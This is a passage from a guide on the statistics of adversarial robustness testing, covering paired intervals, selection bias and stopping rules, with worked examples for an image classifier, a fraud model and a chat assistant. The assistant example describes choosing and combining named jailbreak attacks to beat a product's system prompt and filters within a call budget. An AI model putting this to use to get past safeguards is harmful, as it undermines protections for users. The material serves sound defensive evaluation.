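Suppose attacks A and B are tested on the same 100 requests. Both succeed on 50, only A succeeds on 14, only B succeeds on 4, and neither succeeds on 32, so A's success rate is 64% and B's is 54%. If each attack had been tested on a separate set of 100 requests, this 10-point difference would not be statistically significant. With pairing, the standard error of the difference is 4.1 points, so the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about 2 to 18 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general because they give more precise results without extra resources.

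If the attacks succeed on different requests, pairing doesn't reduce the standard error and may make it larger than with separate sets. In that case, though, the tester should consider using both attacks anyway.

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Near-duplicate requests aren't, and Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request subset of AdvBench that excludes them. Repeated runs on the same request aren't independent either. *The Great Pretender* (2026) ran 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each and calculated its intervals as if it had 5,000 separate cases. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers this way. If the five runs on each prompt always had the same outcome, the intervals would be less than half as wide as they should be. Averaging each prompt's runs before calculating the intervals avoids the problem. On two sets of exam-style questions in related groups,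 Miller found that the correct standard errors were about two and three times those that assume independence.

The ordinary formula also breaks down near 0% and 100%. An attack that fails on all 50 requests has a standard error of zero, which would suggest that its true success rate is certainly zero. *The Great Pretender* uses the Wilson interval, which avoids this:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

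For no successes in 50 cases, the interval runs from 0% to 7.1%.

### Why does the best of ten attacks look better than it is?

Suppose a tester pilots ten attacks, each on its own set of 50 cases, and all ten have a true success rate of 60%. The highest of the ten results will, by chance, be about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate on average. The winning attack will therefore succeed on about 71% of its pilot cases but will average 60% on new ones.

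Larger pilots shrink this bias. With 200 cases per attack, the winner would appear to succeed on about 65%. Testing all ten attacks on the same cases also helps, because an easy set raises every attack's result without changing which one wins. But only measuring the winner on new cases removes the bias completely. Each version of an attack counts as another candidate, so a pilot with five attacks in four versions each has 20 candidates that could win by luck.

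Testing many differences causes a similar problem. Ten attacks form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven language models on 250 cases each and found significant differences between 14 of the 21 pairs, without correcting for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce about one, so most of the 14 are probably real, but without a correction we can't tell which. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons, re-analysed a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks weren't significant after correction.

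Keeping the best result on each image, however, needs no correction. If ten attacks together fool a classifier on 45% of the test images, the classifier really does misclassify those images. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this combined figure. It would be biased only if successes could be false, as they can be when an unreliable judge scores a language model's outputs.

### When should the tester stop?

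For white-box attacks, the tester can stop once doubling the number of steps no longer raises the success rate. Masked gradients can also cause this plateau, so before stopping, the tester should check for signs of masking and run at least one very different attack.

A tester who only wants to show that a defence can fail can stop at the first confirmed success. Showing that the defence holds is much harder. Suppose 100 independent tries of a jailbreak on one request all fail. With a success rate of 3% per try, this would happen about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out that rate. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 tries would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

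When comparing attacks, the tester should fix the number of cases in advance. Adding cases until one attack is significantly ahead makes it more likely that the lead is due to chance.

### An image classifier with available weights

A developer wants to know whether a new adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier is more robust than the current one. The purpose is to measure a defence, so the tester assumes the attacker has full access to the model and uses the standard $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The main constraint is computing time.

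In the earlier ablation of AutoAttack, its two APGD attacks found nearly all the failures on standard robust models with about 1,440 queries per image, so they are a reasonable place to start. For 1,000 images, they take about 1.4 million queries per model. The tester then runs Square on 200 of the images, which takes up to a million more. Carlini and colleagues suggest a simpler check, trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about 100 images. That would take at least 20 million queries, so Square uses fewer queries here.

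Suppose the new model keeps 56% accuracy under attack and the old one 53%, both measured on the same 1,000 images. Only the new model withstands the attacks on 70 of the images, and only the old one does on 40, so the paired interval for the difference runs from 1 to 5 points. The same difference would not be significant if the models had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 images. Square finds one new failure on the new model and none on the old one, and doubling the APGD steps on a sample of the images changes no results. The developer can reasonably adopt the new model.

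If Square had found 14 new failures among the 200 images on the new model, the tester would have needed to look for masked gradients and design an adaptive attack before comparing the models again. Those failures would have been 7% of the sample, which is more than the lead.

### A fraud model behind an interface

A lender uses a model to reject fraudulent loan applications and wants to estimate how many a determined fraudster could get through. Applicants see only whether the lender approved the loan, and the lender blocks anyone who applies more than 20 times. A fraudster can change the stated income or the size of the loan, but not an existing credit history.

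Twenty applications are far too few for most decision-based attacks, which had 10,000 queries per image in BlackboxBench. Even the phishing experts who won the contest with 320 queries would have needed 16 identities at 20 applications each. That leaves the lender's own fraud analysts, who can use their experience to try to get applications approved, and a transfer attack, which can prepare changes on a substitute model. The transfer attack must keep each application valid, as CaFA does. The lender should test both against the whole system, including any checks by staff.

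Suppose the lender runs a pilot on 50 known frauds that it had rejected, and the analysts get 6 approved within the limit while the transfer attack gets 4. The pilot is too small to show which is better. The lender chooses the analysts because their methods are closer to what fraudsters probably do, and gives them 200 new cases. They get 20 approved, or 10%, with a Wilson interval from 7% to 15%. This estimates the success rate for attackers as skilled as the analysts, and the interval doesn't account for the possibility that real fraudsters are more or less skilled.

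The lender also has the weights, so it can run CaFA directly on the model. If the attack succeeds in 60% of cases, the 10% figure depends heavily on the fraudsters' limited access. The lender should then fix the weaknesses the analysts found, keep the limit on applications and protect the model from copying. A published claim that the model is robust would be unjustified.

### A chat assistant with 100 target calls per request

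A developer wants to measure how often an attacker with 100 calls per request can jailbreak a new assistant. The tester keeps the product's system prompt and filters switched on. Only calls to the target count toward the 100, because those are the scarce ones, and the tester records the attacker model's calls separately.

*Fair ASR*'s results suggest a shortlist of TAP and ReNeLLM, which did best on the newer commercial models, plus Best-of-N and CodeAttack, which cost little to run and work differently. The paper also introduced ReCode, which succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 target calls, compared with 50% for TAP. ReCode combines methods that had done well in the paper's own comparison, so its lead needs independent confirmation. It belongs on the shortlist if the tester can run it, though the example below leaves it out.

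The pilot runs each attack on 50 requests, with up to 100 calls to the target per request, or eight for CodeAttack, for a total of at most 15,400 calls. Suppose TAP succeeds on 29 requests and ReNeLLM on 26, while the others do much worse. The difference of three requests could easily be due to chance. But TAP succeeds on 11 requests where ReNeLLM fails, and ReNeLLM on 8 where TAP fails, so together they succeed on 37.

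That total used 200 calls per request, which is twice the attacker's budget. If the tester recorded the call at which each success occurred, they can work out without rerunning the attacks how many requests would have succeeded with eight calls for CodeAttack and 46 each for TAP and ReNeLLM, provided the attacks don't behave differently with a smaller budget. If the answer is 35 requests, splitting the budget looks better than giving TAP all 100 calls, and a greedy allocation might improve the split further.

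The tester chose this split after seeing the results, so they need to test both options on 200 new requests, which takes up to 40,000 more calls. If the split succeeds on 64% of these requests and TAP on 55%, with a paired interval of 3 to 15 points for the difference, the tester should use the split for future measurements of this assistant. They should repeat the pilot when the model or its filters change substantially.

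The tester should read a sample of the supposed successes from each attack, since a judge's mistakes add up over 100 responses. The tester should also send some of the requests unchanged 100 times each, as Nguyen and colleagues did. If this baseline does as well as the attacks, the attacks add little beyond repeating the request.

### What to report

Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, carefully adapted attacks to a long one of similar attacks with default settings. They also say that their own checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. With the same warning, a report on a choice of attack should include:

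- the purpose and the threat model, including what the attacker knows about the defence
- the exact version of the target, with its system prompt, filters and temperature if it is a language model
- the attacks tried, including those that failed, with their settings and how the tester chose them
- the budget for each attack, and success rates at several budgets or perturbation sizes
- the definition of success, and how often the judge agreed with people on responses from each attack
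- the number of independent cases, with intervals and paired differences
- which results come from the pilot and which from new cases
- the model's performance on ordinary inputs, with and without the defence
- the reason for stopping
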